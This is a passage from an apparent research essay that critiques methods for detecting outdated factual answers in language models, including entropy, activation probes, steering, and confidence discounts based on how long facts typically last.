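The survey of uncertainty methods instead makes the fixed-model argument, using the example of a user who asks how many goals Messi has scored this year. That argument doesn't rely on geometry and holds for every detector in the test, but it doesn't rule out a score being higher for some outdated answers than for correct ones.

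Tuchel's case suggests how that can happen. By September 2022, PSG had appointed two more coaches since Tuchel, and Llama-2's training text could have included all three names. Splitting probability among them would raise the entropy of the answer "Tuchel". The entropy would have been just as high on the day of the cutoff, and it would be the same if PSG had never changed its coach again. The alarm would therefore be a response to coaching changes in the training text, and would not detect the change that came later.

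Tom Wolf, by contrast, had governed Pennsylvania since 2015, so the training text included no newer governor. On this account, the entropy of "Wolf" should be close to the entropy of a correct answer about a similar post, and lower than the average of 1.99 for stale recall. If so, entropy would miss more ordinary stale answers than the 55% escape rate suggests. This would be easy to test, but the paper reports no entropy for this category.

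### Other tests on facts that change

Earlier researchers asked whether models are less certain about facts that can change. Marjanović, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *DYNAMICQA*, expected higher semantic entropy for such facts, because the training text should contain several competing answers. They compared 2,500 "static" facts, which nobody had edited on Wikidata, with 2,495 "temporal" ones that had more than one edit. The differences were small and inconsistent. Mean entropy was 17.7 for static and 17.4 for temporal facts in Llama 2, 11.5 and 11.7 in Mistral, and 10.4 and 11.1 in Qwen2. (The values are so high because this version of the measure doesn't rescale the probabilities of the answers to sum to 1.)

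Dey, Ounis and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Fact Conflicts in LLMs*, reran these experiments and found that edit counts are a poor sign that a fact has changed, because an editor may be correcting or clarifying an entry. The director of a film, for example, does not change but could still be counted as a temporal fact. Dey and colleagues also corrected an error in how the original code computed accuracy without supporting text. After the correction, the three models answered 17% to 23% of static questions and 12% to 18% of temporal ones correctly. As in the test by Elbadry and colleagues, most of the answers being compared are therefore wrong.

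*MuLan* (2024), a dataset by Fierro and colleagues, avoids the problem with edit counts by sorting facts by type, so who holds an office is a changeable fact whatever its editing history. The models' confidence, measured as the probability of the answer's first token, was significantly lower for changeable facts than for unchangeable ones with a single answer. Their accuracy was also lower. When Dey and colleagues ran Llama 2 on this dataset, it got 56% of the single-answer unchangeable facts right and 39% of the changeable ones.

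Confidence thus partly indicates which type of fact a question concerns. An operator could use it to decide which answers to check more often, although the wording of the question usually shows the type anyway. Confidence does not help identify which offices have a new holder.

*Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (Hossain, Saha and colleagues, 2026) examines cases where the newer fact did reach the training data. The researchers collected 8,746 changes of office-holder from Wikidata and tested four base models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They call a case a conflict when the model gives the older name a higher probability if the question has no date, but gives the newer name a higher probability if the question includes a date from the new holder's term. Among the records where the model showed enough knowledge of the newer name, between 4% and 10% were conflicts. These answers are outdated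 but not stale as defined here.

Hossain and colleagues trained a linear probe to recognise conflicts from activations rather than from confidence or entropy scores. On offices and organisations absent from its training data, its AUROC was between 0.47 and 0.66. At the chosen threshold, the probe for Mistral caught 16 of 71 conflicts and raised 130 false alarms. The false-alarm rate was 29% for heads of state and 26% for chief executives, but only 6% to 13% for the other posts. Heads of state and chief executives also had the highest rates of conflict, so the probe may have learned which types of post tend to produce outdated answers rather than how to recognise those answers.

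Putting a date before the question worked much better than this probe, making the models prefer the newer name in 61% to 81% of the conflicts. An operator could add the date to every query without detecting conflicts first. However, these percentages come from comparing the probabilities of two given names. When the models wrote freely, no method consistently produced the newer name. The date also cannot help with a true stale answer, where the model never learned the newer name.

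The largest model in these tests on changing facts is Gemma 3 12B, which Dey and colleagues included. A leading model would probably know far more of the unchanged facts in the test by Elbadry and colleagues, which would raise $r$ in the formula above and allow a good error detector to score higher. But it would probably also confabulate less about the changed facts and more often name the person who held the post at the model's training cutoff, and that kind of error should be the hardest to detect with entropy. These two effects push the AUROC in opposite directions, so the 0.53 measured in small models is a poor guide to the AUROC in a leading model.

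## Whether internal activations show that a fact has changed

Elbadry and colleagues trained a probe on examples of changed facts. It averaged an AUROC of 0.89 over the six models, while their eleven other detectors stayed close to chance. This is surprising because a frozen model's activations, like its log, are the same whether or not the fact has changed. The probe must therefore be responding to something other than the change itself.

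### Training the probe

When a language model processes text, it computes a long list of numbers for every token at every layer. These numbers are its activations, and Llama-2-7B has 4,096 of them per token and layer. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

$$\hat{y} = \sigma(w \cdot h + b),$$

where $h$ is the list of activations, $w$ the list of weights, $b$ a constant, and $\sigma$ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and the score depends on how far $h$ lies along it.

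Elbadry and colleagues trained a separate probe for each model:

1. The model answered the queries, and they recorded its activations at the first meaningful token of each answer.
2. They labeled a query 1 if the correct holder for the year in the query took office after the model's cutoff, and 0 otherwise. "Who governs Pennsylvania in 2024?" gets a 1 for Llama-2, because Josh Shapiro took office after that model's cutoff.
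3. They fitted the weights on 80% of the facts, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero, and tested the probe on the other 20%.
4. They repeated this for every layer and reported the best one. Choosing the best of 27 to 43 layers flatters the result a little, but the top five layers in each model were within 0.007 of one another.

The label depends only on the question. If a post changed hands after the cutoff, the case counts as positive whether Llama-2 gave an outdated name or invented one. Most of its answers about such posts were invented names. A high score therefore means that the correct answer has probably changed, whatever the model said.

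| Model | Cutoff | AUROC, all query years | AUROC, only years after the cutoff (95% interval) | Best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | September 2022 | 0.98 | 0.95 (0.93–0.97) | 24 |
| Mistral-7B | September 2023 | 0.97 | 0.93 (0.90–0.96) | 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | December 2023 | 0.96 | 0.93 (0.90–0.96) | 29 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | June 2024 | 0.96 | 0.85 (0.78–0.92) | 10 |
| Gemma-2-9B | June 2024 | 0.96 | 0.83 (0.74–0.89) | 33 |
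| Gemma-2-2B | June 2024 | 0.94 | 0.84 (0.78–0.91) | 13 |

The scores computed over all query years are inflated, because a probe can get many labels right from the year alone. Restricting the test to years after the cutoff lowers the AUROC by 0.07 on average. The year could contribute more than this drop, which Elbadry and colleagues treat as an upper bound, because the restriction removes only part of the year's effect. Llama-2's restricted test still mixes questions about 2023 through 2026, and a post is more likely to have changed hands by 2026 than by 2023. A full control would compare only questions about the same year.

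The team ruled out a simpler explanation, that the probe responds whenever a model names a former office-holder. For some posts, Llama-2 named people who had left before its training cutoff. Some of those posts had changed hands again since the cutoff, and others had not. The probe's average score, before conversion to a probability, was +4.1 for the posts that had changed hands again and −5.7 for the rest. In the other five models, the averages had the same signs but the gaps were smaller.

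### Comparing the probe with correctness and uncertainty

Elbadry and colleagues tested whether their probe was just an indirect measure of the model's confidence. They compared it in several ways with their correctness probe and their uncertainty probe, which predicts whether an answer's entropy is high.

They started with the angles between the probes' directions. The cosine of the angle between two directions,

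$$\cos(w_1, w_2) = \frac{w_1 \cdot w_2}{\lVert w_1 \rVert\, \lVert w_2 \rVert},$$

is 1 or −1 if they lie along the same line and 0 if they are at right angles. Between the changed-fact probe and the other two, it never exceeded 0.14 in size. That sounds decisive, but nearly all pairs of directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions are close to right angles. The cosine of two random ones is usually within about 0.03 of zero. The correctness and uncertainty probes were also almost at right angles to each other (at most 0.15), even though their scores were clearly related, with correlations between −0.13 and −0.40. So this test misses a relationship that everyone agrees exists.

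Comparing the scores themselves is more informative. The changed-fact score correlated only weakly with the correctness score (−0.02 to −0.12) and with the uncertainty score.

The team then removed the correctness and uncertainty directions from the activations and retrained the probe on what was left. If the changed-fact signal were a mixture of the two, this should have destroyed it, but the AUROC changed by at most 0.001. They also ran a stricter version, in which they found and deleted the best remaining direction for correctness ten times. This changed the AUROC by less than 0.013. In Llama-2 and Llama-3.1, the change was about ten times what deleting random directions produced, so the signal may overlap slightly with correctness. Deletion is also a weak test when a model spreads information over many directions, since ten deletions changed even the AUROCs of the correctness and uncertainty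 probes by no more than 0.020.

In one analysis, however, questions about changed facts did lie, on average, towards the uncertain side. Instead of training a probe, Elbadry and colleagues subtracted the average activation for unchanged facts from the average for changed facts, and the average for confident answers from the average for uncertain ones. The cosine between these two differences was between 0.09 and 0.60. They attribute this to features such as unfamiliar names, which the trained probe learns to ignore. This explanation is plausible and fits the weak correlations between scores.

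I expect a probe for the year in the question would also pass most of these tests, since whether a question is about 2024 or 2026 has little to do with whether a small model knows the answer. The tests show that the tested probe measures something other than confidence, but not that it measures whether a fact has changed.

### Identical prompts, different cutoffs

Elbadry and colleagues compared models with different cutoffs to show that the probe depends on what a model has learned, not on the question. Luis Enrique became coach of PSG in July 2023, after Llama-2's cutoff and before Qwen-2.5's. If both models get the prompt "Who coaches PSG in 2025?", Llama-2's probe should give a high score and Qwen-2.5's a low one.

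For each pair of models, the team took the facts that changed between the two cutoffs and calculated how often the earlier model's probe scored higher than the later model's. The result was between 0.975 and 0.998 in all twelve pairs, which had 128 to 985 prompts each. In the seven pairs with a reported error rate, only the later model's probe signalled a change on at most 0.2% of prompts. The paper concludes that this rules out every explanation based on the question, because both models were given the same question.

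It does not rule out the year, because each model has its own probe, trained on labels that depend on that model's cutoff. Suppose each probe only subtracted its model's cutoff from the year in the prompt. For the PSG question, Llama-2's probe would give $2025 - 2022.7 = 2.3$ and Qwen-2.5's would give $2025 - 2024.5 = 0.5$. The model with the earlier cutoff would score higher on every prompt, so these probes would get a perfect 1.0 and an error rate of zero without any information about PSG. Both would signal a change for this question, which is wrong for Qwen-2.5, but the reported error rate doesn't count such cases.

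Van Adrichem and colleagues found that the year at which a model switches from "was" to "is" or "will" tracks its training cutoff. In OLMo2-7B, they found a single direction that controls the tense, at the year's last token in layers 4 to 22. When they replaced the activation along that direction with the one from a different year, the verb changed to match. They found no such direction in an untrained model. A linear probe can therefore read from activations whether a year lies before or after the end of the training data, and that alone may be enough to pass the comparison.

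The year can't explain all of the results, though. Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B have cutoffs only three months apart, in September and December 2023, and the restricted training data for both probes start in 2024. Probes that had learned only the year should behave almost identically, yet Mistral's scored higher on 99.2% of 128 prompts. Perhaps Llama-3.1 learned about the changes of autumn 2023. But the probes may also have memorised the labels. The paper does not describe holding these facts out, and the usual split puts 80% of all facts in the training set. Since the dataset has only 3,511 queries and an activation has thousands of numbers, a linear probe has enough parameters to fit individual facts. Memorisation would also explain why these results are higher than the 0.83 to 0.95 that the probes achieved on unseen facts.

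Repeating the comparison on held-out facts, with the query year fixed, would resolve much of this uncertainty. It would also help to relabel the data with a false cutoff, such as June 2019, and retrain the probe. If the probe worked just as well, its success with the real cutoff would be weak evidence about what the model has or hasn't learned.

### How models retrieve the holder for a given year

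Elbadry and colleagues also traced how a model uses the year. They ran a model on a question it answered correctly, such as one about 2016, and on the same question with the year changed to one for which the answer is different. They then copied the activation at one token and layer from the first run into the second and measured how much of the model's preference for the first answer this restored.

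In the first half of the network, copying the activation at the year restored nearly all of it. In later layers this had almost no effect, because the information had moved to the name of the country, club or company (in Llama-2 and Mistral) or to the end of the prompt (in the other four models). The team attributes the difference to the extra tokens that the newer models' chat formats place before the answer.

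Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026), in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, support that explanation. They tested four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on plain sentences to complete, such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for", and found that all four used both routes. Copying the activation at "Ronaldo" from a 2010 sentence into a 2020 sentence made Real Madrid more likely and Juventus less likely, and hardly changed the likelihood of his other clubs. Adding a general "2010" signal estimated from other people's names instead produced at most about a quarter of the effect, so most of what the year changes is specific to Ronaldo.

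This is good evidence that models store several holders of the same post and use the year to select one. But all the sentences were about 2010 to 2020, which the training text covers, and Niwa and colleagues kept only cases where the model correctly named at least two holders. If someone took the post after the training cutoff, the model has not stored that person as a holder and so cannot select them.

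Elbadry and colleagues believe their probe detects the outcome of this choice, which happens in layers 16 to 19 in Llama-2 and Mistral. Llama-2's best probe fits that explanation because it is in layer 24, after the choice, but Mistral's is in layer 6. At that depth the activation can contain the year, the name of the club and the first piece of the answer, but not a comparison of coaches that happens ten layers later. *Identifying Temporal Features within Transcoders for Time Sensitive Factual Recall* (2026) reports features for specific years from layer 4 onwards, so the year is available to an early probe.

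The team also compared how the layers build up the score of the model's chosen name when that name is outdated and when it is invented. The two profiles were very similar, with correlations of 0.82 to 0.997, and peaked at the same layer in every model. According to the paper, this explains why confidence can't distinguish outdated names from invented ones. I'm not convinced, because a correlation measures how similar the profiles are in shape, not in size, and the average entropy of the two kinds of answer did differ. The paper also gives no profile for correct answers. If that profile looks the same, the similarity just reflects how these models produce names.

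A separate probe distinguished outdated names from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.995. It could help sort errors, but its performance may partly reflect how famous the post is, because small models are more likely to invent names for obscure posts.

### Steering: a signal that models normally don't use

A probe can find information in a model that the model never uses. *When and How Long?* (Fadnavis, Kanakaraj and Wyss, 2026) gives an example from questions about the time between two dates. A probe could read the day of the year from the activations almost perfectly, but deleting the direction the probe used left the model's answers unchanged.

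Elbadry and colleagues found something similar. They used only questions about heads of government, and computed a direction by subtracting the average activation for correct answers from the average for outdated names. Deleting this direction changed none of 300 answers in Llama-2, 4% in Gemma-2-2B, 8% in Llama-3.1 and 9% in Mistral.

Adding the direction had much larger effects. The team added it at a strength equal to the average size of the whole activation, which is a very big push, and measured the change in each name's logit, or raw score:

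| Model | Outdated name the model had given | Current holder |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | −3.50 | +0.03 |
| Mistral-7B | −3.56 | +0.20 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −1.74 | +0.72 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | −2.70 | +0.53 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −6.51 | +4.04 |

In Llama-2, the push made the outdated name less likely but hardly moved the current holder's logit, so this result doesn't show that the model knows the new holder. When the model's original answer was correct, the same push made that answer less likely too, and in three of five models it made former holders more likely. Elbadry and colleagues conclude that the direction represents competition between possible holders rather than staleness itself, which seems right.

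They report no comparison with a random push of the same size, so some of the effect may come from the strength of the disturbance. Hossain and colleagues included that control when they studied cases where the newer name was in the training text, and they conclude that the preference for the older name depends on a particular direction. The steering experiment is also limited evidence about the probe, because the team used a difference between averages rather than the direction the probe had learned.

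### What the probe could be reading

A frozen model's activations depend only on the question and on what the model learned before its cutoff. Write $x$ for the question including its year, $D_\tau$ for the training text and $h$ for the activations, and let $W=1$ mean that the answer has changed since the cutoff. Then

$$P(W=1 \mid h, x, D_\tau) = P(W=1 \mid x, D_\tau).$$

The activations contain no information about the change beyond what is in the training text and the question, so even the best possible probe can only forecast whether the fact has changed. Only the probe's labels add information from after the cutoff. From them, the probe can learn how often certain kinds of positions have changed holders, but not what happened to a position missing from its training set. An AUROC of 0.95 means that the changes in the test were easy to forecast, and there are several ways to forecast them.

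**The year and the kind of post.** Football clubs replace coaches far more often than companies change owners. Suppose that half the questions are about coaches, with a 40% chance of a change each year, and half are about owners, with a 5% chance. The questions are spread evenly over the years after the cutoff. A probe that can read only these two things would score:

| What the probe reads | Questions cover four years after the cutoff | Questions cover two years |
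|---|---|---|
| Only the year | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Only the kind of post | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Both | 0.86 | 0.81 |

I made up the rates, so the exact values don't matter much. Such a probe still achieves most of the real probes' performance without using any information about individual clubs or companies. Its score also falls when the questions cover fewer years, as the real scores did for the three models with the latest cutoffs. There were also fewer changed facts to learn from in those models, which may be the larger reason for their lower scores.

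It is easy to tell from a model's activations whether a fact is of a kind that can change. Fierro and colleagues trained linear probes on their *MuLan* dataset to tell changeable facts from unchangeable ones and tested them on types of fact absent from training. The probes were right 74% to 89% of the time, compared with 60% to 64% for a simple classifier given only the words of the question templates. Elbadry and colleagues do not report a similar comparison, which is the most important omission from their paper. Comparing their results with those of a classifier that used the year, the kind of post and the post's past turnover would show how much the activations add.

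Training text often contains signs of a change before it happens. Pennsylvania limits its governors to two consecutive terms, and Tom Wolf's second term was due to end in January 2023. A model trained on text up to September 2022 could have learned that someone else would be governor in 2024, even though it answered "Wolf". Such signs are promising for detecting changes in heads of government, because of elections and fixed terms, but they should help much less with coaches, whose clubs often dismiss them without warning.

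Pęzik and colleagues found that cutoffs are imprecise, so some training text may also describe the change itself. The cutoffs used for Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B are the months in which their developers released them. Their training text must end earlier, so some changes labeled as known to the model probably happened after that text ends. Other models could have been trained on text from after their stated cutoff. Both errors affect only changes close to the cutoff.

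If Llama-2 activates the names of Thomas Tuchel and two later PSG coaches, that shows that PSG replaces its coaches often and will probably do so again. The steering results suggest that models do represent past holders of a post as competing answers. But this competition, like the entropy of the answer "Tuchel", reflects only turnover before the cutoff.

A model's activations can show how recently it learned something. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) trained Llama-3.2-1B on six sets of facts, one after another. The facts were about real people under made-up names, so the model could not know them from earlier training. A linear probe on the model's activations could then tell names in the first set from names in the last with over 90% accuracy, including names the probe had not been trained on. The model's confidence did not explain the signal. Thirty more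 rounds of training on all six sets mixed together reduced the accuracy only to about 63%.

A record like this might show which facts a model last saw a long time ago. But developers usually shuffle their main training text, so a news story from 2015 can come after one from 2022. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues mixed the six sets from the start, the probe did no better than guessing. The signal is more likely to matter when a developer updates a model in stages with progressively newer text.

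I suspect the year and the usual turnover of a post explain most of the probe's success. Competition between names is probably one way a model represents that turnover. Announced changes may also help for elected offices. None of these requires the model to contain information about the event itself, and someone with the year and a table of average tenures could make similar forecasts without looking inside the model.

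### Using the probe in practice

An operator needs the model's activations to run such a probe. Anyone can get them from a model with published weights, but for Claude, ChatGPT or Gemini only the provider can. Once trained, the probe adds almost no compute, because it needs only one weighted sum per answer and no extra samples.

Training the probe is harder because the operator needs examples of facts that changed after the model's cutoff, and a new model has few of them. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, for example, a probe would have had only about five months of changes to learn from. Having so few examples may make a probe perform worse. A small neural network that Elbadry and colleagues trained on the same labels averaged an AUROC of 0.82 over all six models but scored 0.63 in Qwen-2.5, one of the three models with the latest cutoffs. The probe also has to be retrained for each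 new model, since the activations and the cutoff are different.

Someone with a dated list of office-holders for training the probe could use the same list to check many of the model's answers directly, so the probe is useful only for questions the list doesn't cover. Elbadry and colleagues tested the probe on new facts of the same four kinds, so we don't know how well it would work on drug guidelines or tax rules. We also don't know how well it would work in models with more than 9 billion parameters.

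Another problem is that the test queries all name a year, which ordinary questions often don't. If a user asks "Who chairs the Federal Reserve?", the probe gives the same score in January as in June. An operator could add the date to the question, and the score might then rise over time, but it would rise whether or not Powell was still chair.

That could still help an assistant decide which questions to send to a search engine. Elbadry and colleagues state that using the probe this way gives similar accuracy with fewer searches, but they report no figures.

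## Discounting confidence by how long a fact usually lasts

Coaches change more often than capital cities, so an operator can estimate how long each kind of fact usually lasts and lower the model's confidence accordingly. The operator then has a measure of the risk that an answer is outdated, which rises as the model ages and doesn't require access to the model's activations.

Such an estimate concerns whether an answer can change, but the operator wants to know whether it has changed. The answer to "Who chairs the Federal Reserve?" could change on both May 1 and June 1, 2026. It was the same on May 1 as in January, but it had changed by June 1. Whether an answer can change depends almost entirely on the question, while whether it has changed also depends on the model's cutoff and today's date, which is why Elbadry and colleagues gave the same question different labels for different models.

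### Recognising answers that can change

*Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?* (Pletenev, Marina and colleagues, 2025) studied the first property using EverGreenQA, a dataset of 4,757 questions in seven languages, mostly from real users of a chat assistant. Linguists labeled each question "evergreen" or "mutable", and usually treated a fact as evergreen if it had stayed the same for 20 to 30 years.

They then took 200 questions of each type and measured 11 models' uncertainty as perplexity and average token entropy. The correlation between uncertainty and the label was only 0.17 to 0.35. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, that corresponds to an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.70 for telling mutable from evergreen questions. The paper describes a weak trend towards higher correlations in larger models, but in Llama 3.1 the correlation with entropy fell from 0.33 for the 8B version to 0.21 for the 70B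 version.

Post-training may hide some of the difference in confidence between unchangeable and changeable facts. In *MuLan*, the base version of Llama 2 had an average confidence of 0.55 on unchangeable facts with a single answer and 0.28 on changeable facts. The chat version averaged 0.88 and 0.79.

A classifier that reads only the question does much better. Pletenev and colleagues trained a small multilingual text model on 3,487 of their questions and tested it on the other 1,270. It averaged a weighted F1 of 0.906 over the seven languages, where 1 is perfect and both missed cases and false alarms lower the score. Random guessing scored 0.637. GPT-4.1, given ten examples and asked to classify each question directly, scored 0.807.

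The classifier made about twice as many errors on evergreen questions as on mutable ones. It also wrongly labeled "How many works has Stephen King written?" as evergreen. Pletenev and colleagues point out that questions about a person become evergreen when that person dies, so whether a question is evergreen can itself depend on recent news.

Knowing that an answer can change does little to predict whether a model's answer is right. With Llama 3.1 8B on six standard question sets, the classifier's score alone predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.47 to 0.52. Combining it with uncertainty scores raised the best AUROC by 0.01 to 0.03 on four sets, made no difference on one and lowered it on another. Old reference answers may be part of the reason. One set still gives Beijing as the next host of the Winter Olympics, so a model that gives that outdated answer is marked correct. The paper lists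 Milan as the answer for 2025, which has also been out of date since the Games of February 2026.

The distinction between mutable and evergreen questions did predict when GPT-4o searched the web. Its searches correlated with whether a question was mutable at 0.66 or higher, and with the uncertainty scores at 0.36 or lower. Those scores came from other models, so GPT-4o's own uncertainty might have predicted its searches better than those scores did.

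### Old answers scored against a new answer key

The standard experiment on lowering confidence with age is in Zhang and Choi (2023), *Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts*. It used 322 real search queries for which annotators had recorded the correct answers in 2018 and 2021. The answers to 157 had changed. This share is much higher than it would be in ordinary traffic because the researchers chose questions that depend on time.

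The researchers tested two systems, both small by today's standards. T5 answers from memory, and DPR finds its answers in a copy of Wikipedia from December 2018. They trained a separate program on 2018 answers to give each of the systems' answers a confidence score.

| | T5 | DPR |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy against 2018 answers | 36.0% | 37.9% |
| Accuracy against 2021 answers | 17.4% | 17.1% |
| Calibration error against 2018 answers | 0.13 | 0.22 |
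| Calibration error against 2021 answers | 0.265 | 0.433 |

The systems' answers and confidence scores were the same in both comparisons, and only the answer key differed. This illustrates the general argument about fixed models with real questions.

Suppose an operator in 2018 set a confidence threshold so that 55% of the answers shown to users were correct. With the same threshold in 2021, only 27.2% of the answers shown from T5 would be correct, and 22.4% of those from DPR.

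### The discount formula

Zhang and Choi first trained a small language model to predict how long a fact will last. They turned each question and answer into a statement and added the word "lasting" and two blanks. The model then gave a probability to each of 13 durations, from seconds to centuries. They trained it on dated facts from Wikidata, measuring each duration from the start of one answer to the start of the next.

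On the search queries, the predictions were within three years of the true duration 65% of the time, compared with 11% for a baseline that always predicted the average. The mean error was still more than eight years, so some predictions must have been decades off.

The discount multiplies the confidence by the predicted probability that the fact outlasts the time since training:

$$c' = c \times P(D \ge m),$$

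where $c$ is the original confidence, $D$ the duration of the fact and $m$ the time from training to the question. Suppose a model is 0.9 sure who coaches a football club, its training data ended three years ago, and 40% of such facts last at least three years. The discounted confidence is $0.9 \times 0.4 = 0.36$. For a capital city with a 99% chance of lasting that long, it is 0.89.

Multiplication makes sense because an answer is right today if it was right at the cutoff and the fact has not changed since. The result is reliable only if confidence is calibrated at the cutoff and the predicted durations are realistic.

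Zhang and Choi also tried a cruder version that predicts a single duration and sets confidence to zero once that time has passed. It did worse on calibration for both systems and lowered their AUROCs.

### Better calibration, nearly the same ranking

The table compares the discount with two alternatives. The "equal cut" lowers every answer's confidence by the same amount, chosen so that average confidence falls as much as it does under the discount. "Perfect knowledge" sets confidence to zero for exactly the questions whose answers changed. AUROC here measures how well confidence ranks correct answers above wrong ones.

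| | Calibration error | AUROC | Accuracy above the 55% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5, original confidence | 0.265 | 0.766 | 27.2% |
| T5, discount | 0.131 | 0.765 | 29.3% |
| T5, equal cut | 0.180 | 0.757 | 30.5% |
| T5, perfect knowledge | 0.116 | 0.749 | 47.8% |
| DPR, original confidence | 0.433 | 0.629 | 22.4% |
| DPR, discount | 0.235 | 0.654 | 43.5% |
| DPR, equal cut | 0.259 | 0.627 | 25.6% |
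| DPR, perfect knowledge | 0.172 | 0.708 | 38.7% |

The discount roughly halved the calibration error for both systems. Most of this came from correcting average overconfidence. The equal cut, which ignores what each question is about, achieved almost two-thirds of the improvement for T5 and nearly nine-tenths for DPR.

The discount helped much less in identifying the wrong answers. T5's AUROC was 0.766 before the discount and 0.765 after. DPR's rose by 0.025, but the test had only about 55 correct answers, so each AUROC has a margin of error of roughly ±0.08.

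Discounting confidence can improve calibration without improving the ranking of answers within a topic. Take 100 answers about coaches and 100 about capital cities, all correct at the cutoff and all with a confidence of 0.9. Three years later, 60 of the coaches have left. Because the original scores are all equal, the AUROC for finding stale answers is 0.5. The discount lowers the coach answers to 0.36 and leaves the capital answers at about 0.9, which raises the AUROC to 0.86. Among the coach answers alone, it is still 0.5, because they all score 0.36. The discount identifies the topic where answers go stale, but someone still has to check which coaches left.

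The lack of improvement in T5's AUROC is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because the AUROC fell to 0.749 even when confidence was set to zero using perfect knowledge of which facts had changed. Setting confidence to zero only for wrong answers can never rank a correct answer below a wrong one, so some of T5's answers about changed facts must have been correct in 2021. Perhaps its training text contained newer facts than the 2018 answer key. T5 was also wrong on 64% of the questions in 2018, before any of these changes. Stale answers probably made up only about a quarter of its errors in 2021, and the AUROC does not separate them from the rest.

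The threshold is a better test for T5. Perfect knowledge raised accuracy above the threshold from 27.2% to 47.8%, while the discount raised it to 29.3%, about a tenth of the possible gain, so many confident stale answers stayed above the threshold. DPR's accuracy rose to 43.5%, which is higher than its result with perfect knowledge. This suggests that few answers were left above the threshold and that the percentage is unreliable.

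Zhang and Choi also asked GPT-4 the same questions in May 2023, telling it the date and its cutoff of September 2021. It declined to answer 95% of the questions whose answers had changed between 2018 and 2021, and 79% of the others. If these refusals were used to detect changed answers, the AUROC would be about 0.58. Since the changes came before GPT-4's cutoff, the refusals mainly show caution about facts that can change.

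The discount can also help decide when to look something up. Zhang and Choi used T5's answer from memory unless the fact had at least a 50% chance of having changed, in which case DPR answered from a 2021 copy of Wikipedia. This combination looked up only 45.7% of the questions and got 20.5% right, while always using the 2021 copy got 19.6% right, a difference of about three questions.

### How old the fact was at the cutoff

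The formula counts time from the cutoff, although the fact may already have been true for years. Zhang and Choi give the example of the last volcanic eruption in Iceland. In 2018 the correct answer was 2010, and their model predicted that this answer would last ten years, until 2020. A new eruption made it wrong in March 2021, but the formula had not lowered its confidence because only three years had passed since training.

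The same mistake could affect answers about the Fed chair. If a model estimates that a chair serves eight years and counts from January 2026, "Jerome Powell" seems a safe answer until 2034. But Powell took office in February 2018, so the eight years end in February 2026.

To correct for this, an operator needs the chance that a fact lasts another $m$ years given that it has already lasted $s$ years:

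$$P(D \ge s+m \mid D \ge s) = \frac{P(D \ge s+m)}{P(D \ge s)}.$$

Whether greater age makes a fact safer or riskier depends on the distribution of durations. A common choice is the Weibull distribution, $P(D \ge t) = e^{-(t/\lambda)^{k}}$, where $\lambda$ sets the time scale and $k$ the effect of age. With $\lambda$ at five years, the chance of surviving one more year is:

| | New fact | Ten-year-old fact |
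|---|---|---|
| $k = 0.5$ (age makes a fact safer) | 64% | 93% |
| $k = 1$ (age makes no difference) | 82% | 82% |
| $k = 2$ (age makes a fact riskier) | 96% | 43% |

The original discount is correct for facts of every age only if $k = 1$. Otherwise, it leaves confidence too high in an answer that names an official near the end of a fixed term, and too low in an answer that has already outlasted most others of its kind.

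In *Not All Memories Age the Same*, Karhade (2026) estimated $k$ from the histories of 107 Wikipedia articles and 1,163 simulated patient records. Karhade grouped information that changed in similar ways and measured how long each value lasted before a meaningfully different one replaced it. In every Wikipedia group and nine of the ten medical groups (all but chemotherapy drugs), $k$ was below 1, so the longer a value had lasted, the less likely it was to change.

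This result may partly come from mixing facts that change at different rates. If a group contains some values that change weekly and others that never do, the fast-changing ones soon drop out, and the remaining values seem less likely to change as they age, even if no individual fact has become more stable. The result also applies poorly to elected offices, where the law sets the end of a term. Zhang and Choi suggest that future models should allow for facts that change at regular intervals.

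A model's answer can also be older than its training cutoff. Van Adrichem and colleagues gave base versions of the small OLMo2 models prompts about title-holders. Of the answers, 4% named the holder at the cutoff, 81% named an earlier holder, and 15% named no valid holder. The test used 54 combinations of facts and phrasings, and larger models may do better. But if the answer is "Janet Yellen", a discount that covers only the months since January 2026 is far too small. Pęzik and colleagues found that the cutoff is often uncertain, which adds an error to $m$ for every answer.

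### Early changes and changes of pace

Some facts change much sooner than expected. If an operator has 1,000 answers about facts that each have a 95% chance of still being true, about 50 of the answers will be stale, and the discount will barely lower their confidence. Zhang and Choi acknowledge that their method may leave confidence high when a fact that normally changes once a decade changes after a year.

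The rate at which a fact changes can also shift over time. They note that the answer to "What's the world's tallest building?" has changed more often as technology has improved, so past durations overestimate how long the current answer will last. The opposite error occurs when a television series ends. Their model predicted that the number of episodes of *Touching Evil* would keep changing, although the show was over.

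Piryani, Mert and Jatowt (2026), in *How often do Answers Change?*, built the RecencyQA dataset to study such cases. It sorts 4,031 questions into 12 classes by how soon the answer is likely to change, from "within an hour" to "never". For 1,121 questions, the class depends on context. For example, the leader of the Olympic medal table can change within hours during the Games but stays the same for years between them.

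Without context, the best of six models picked the reference class for 52% of the questions, and for 79% if a neighbouring class also counted. The reference classes came from another model, Llama 3.3 70B, so these scores partly measure agreement between two models. People agreed with the reference classes on 76% of a sample of 240.

In the more relevant test, Gemma 3 27B answered the same question in two contexts that called for different classes. Its accuracy was 47% in one context and 45% in the other, but it got both right in only 14.8% of cases. If the two results were independent, the expected share would be 21%. Gemma apparently tended to stick with one estimate when the situation changed. A model that does this would estimate the same remaining lifetime for the answer "Jerome Powell" in an ordinary month as in the month before a scheduled handover.

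Piryani and colleagues probably overstate how many questions depend on context. They labeled a question context-dependent if Llama gave it different classes when asked repeatedly, even when three other models classified its pace as stable. Some of that variation may just reflect Llama's uncertainty about the right class.

### Discounts in caches and agent memories

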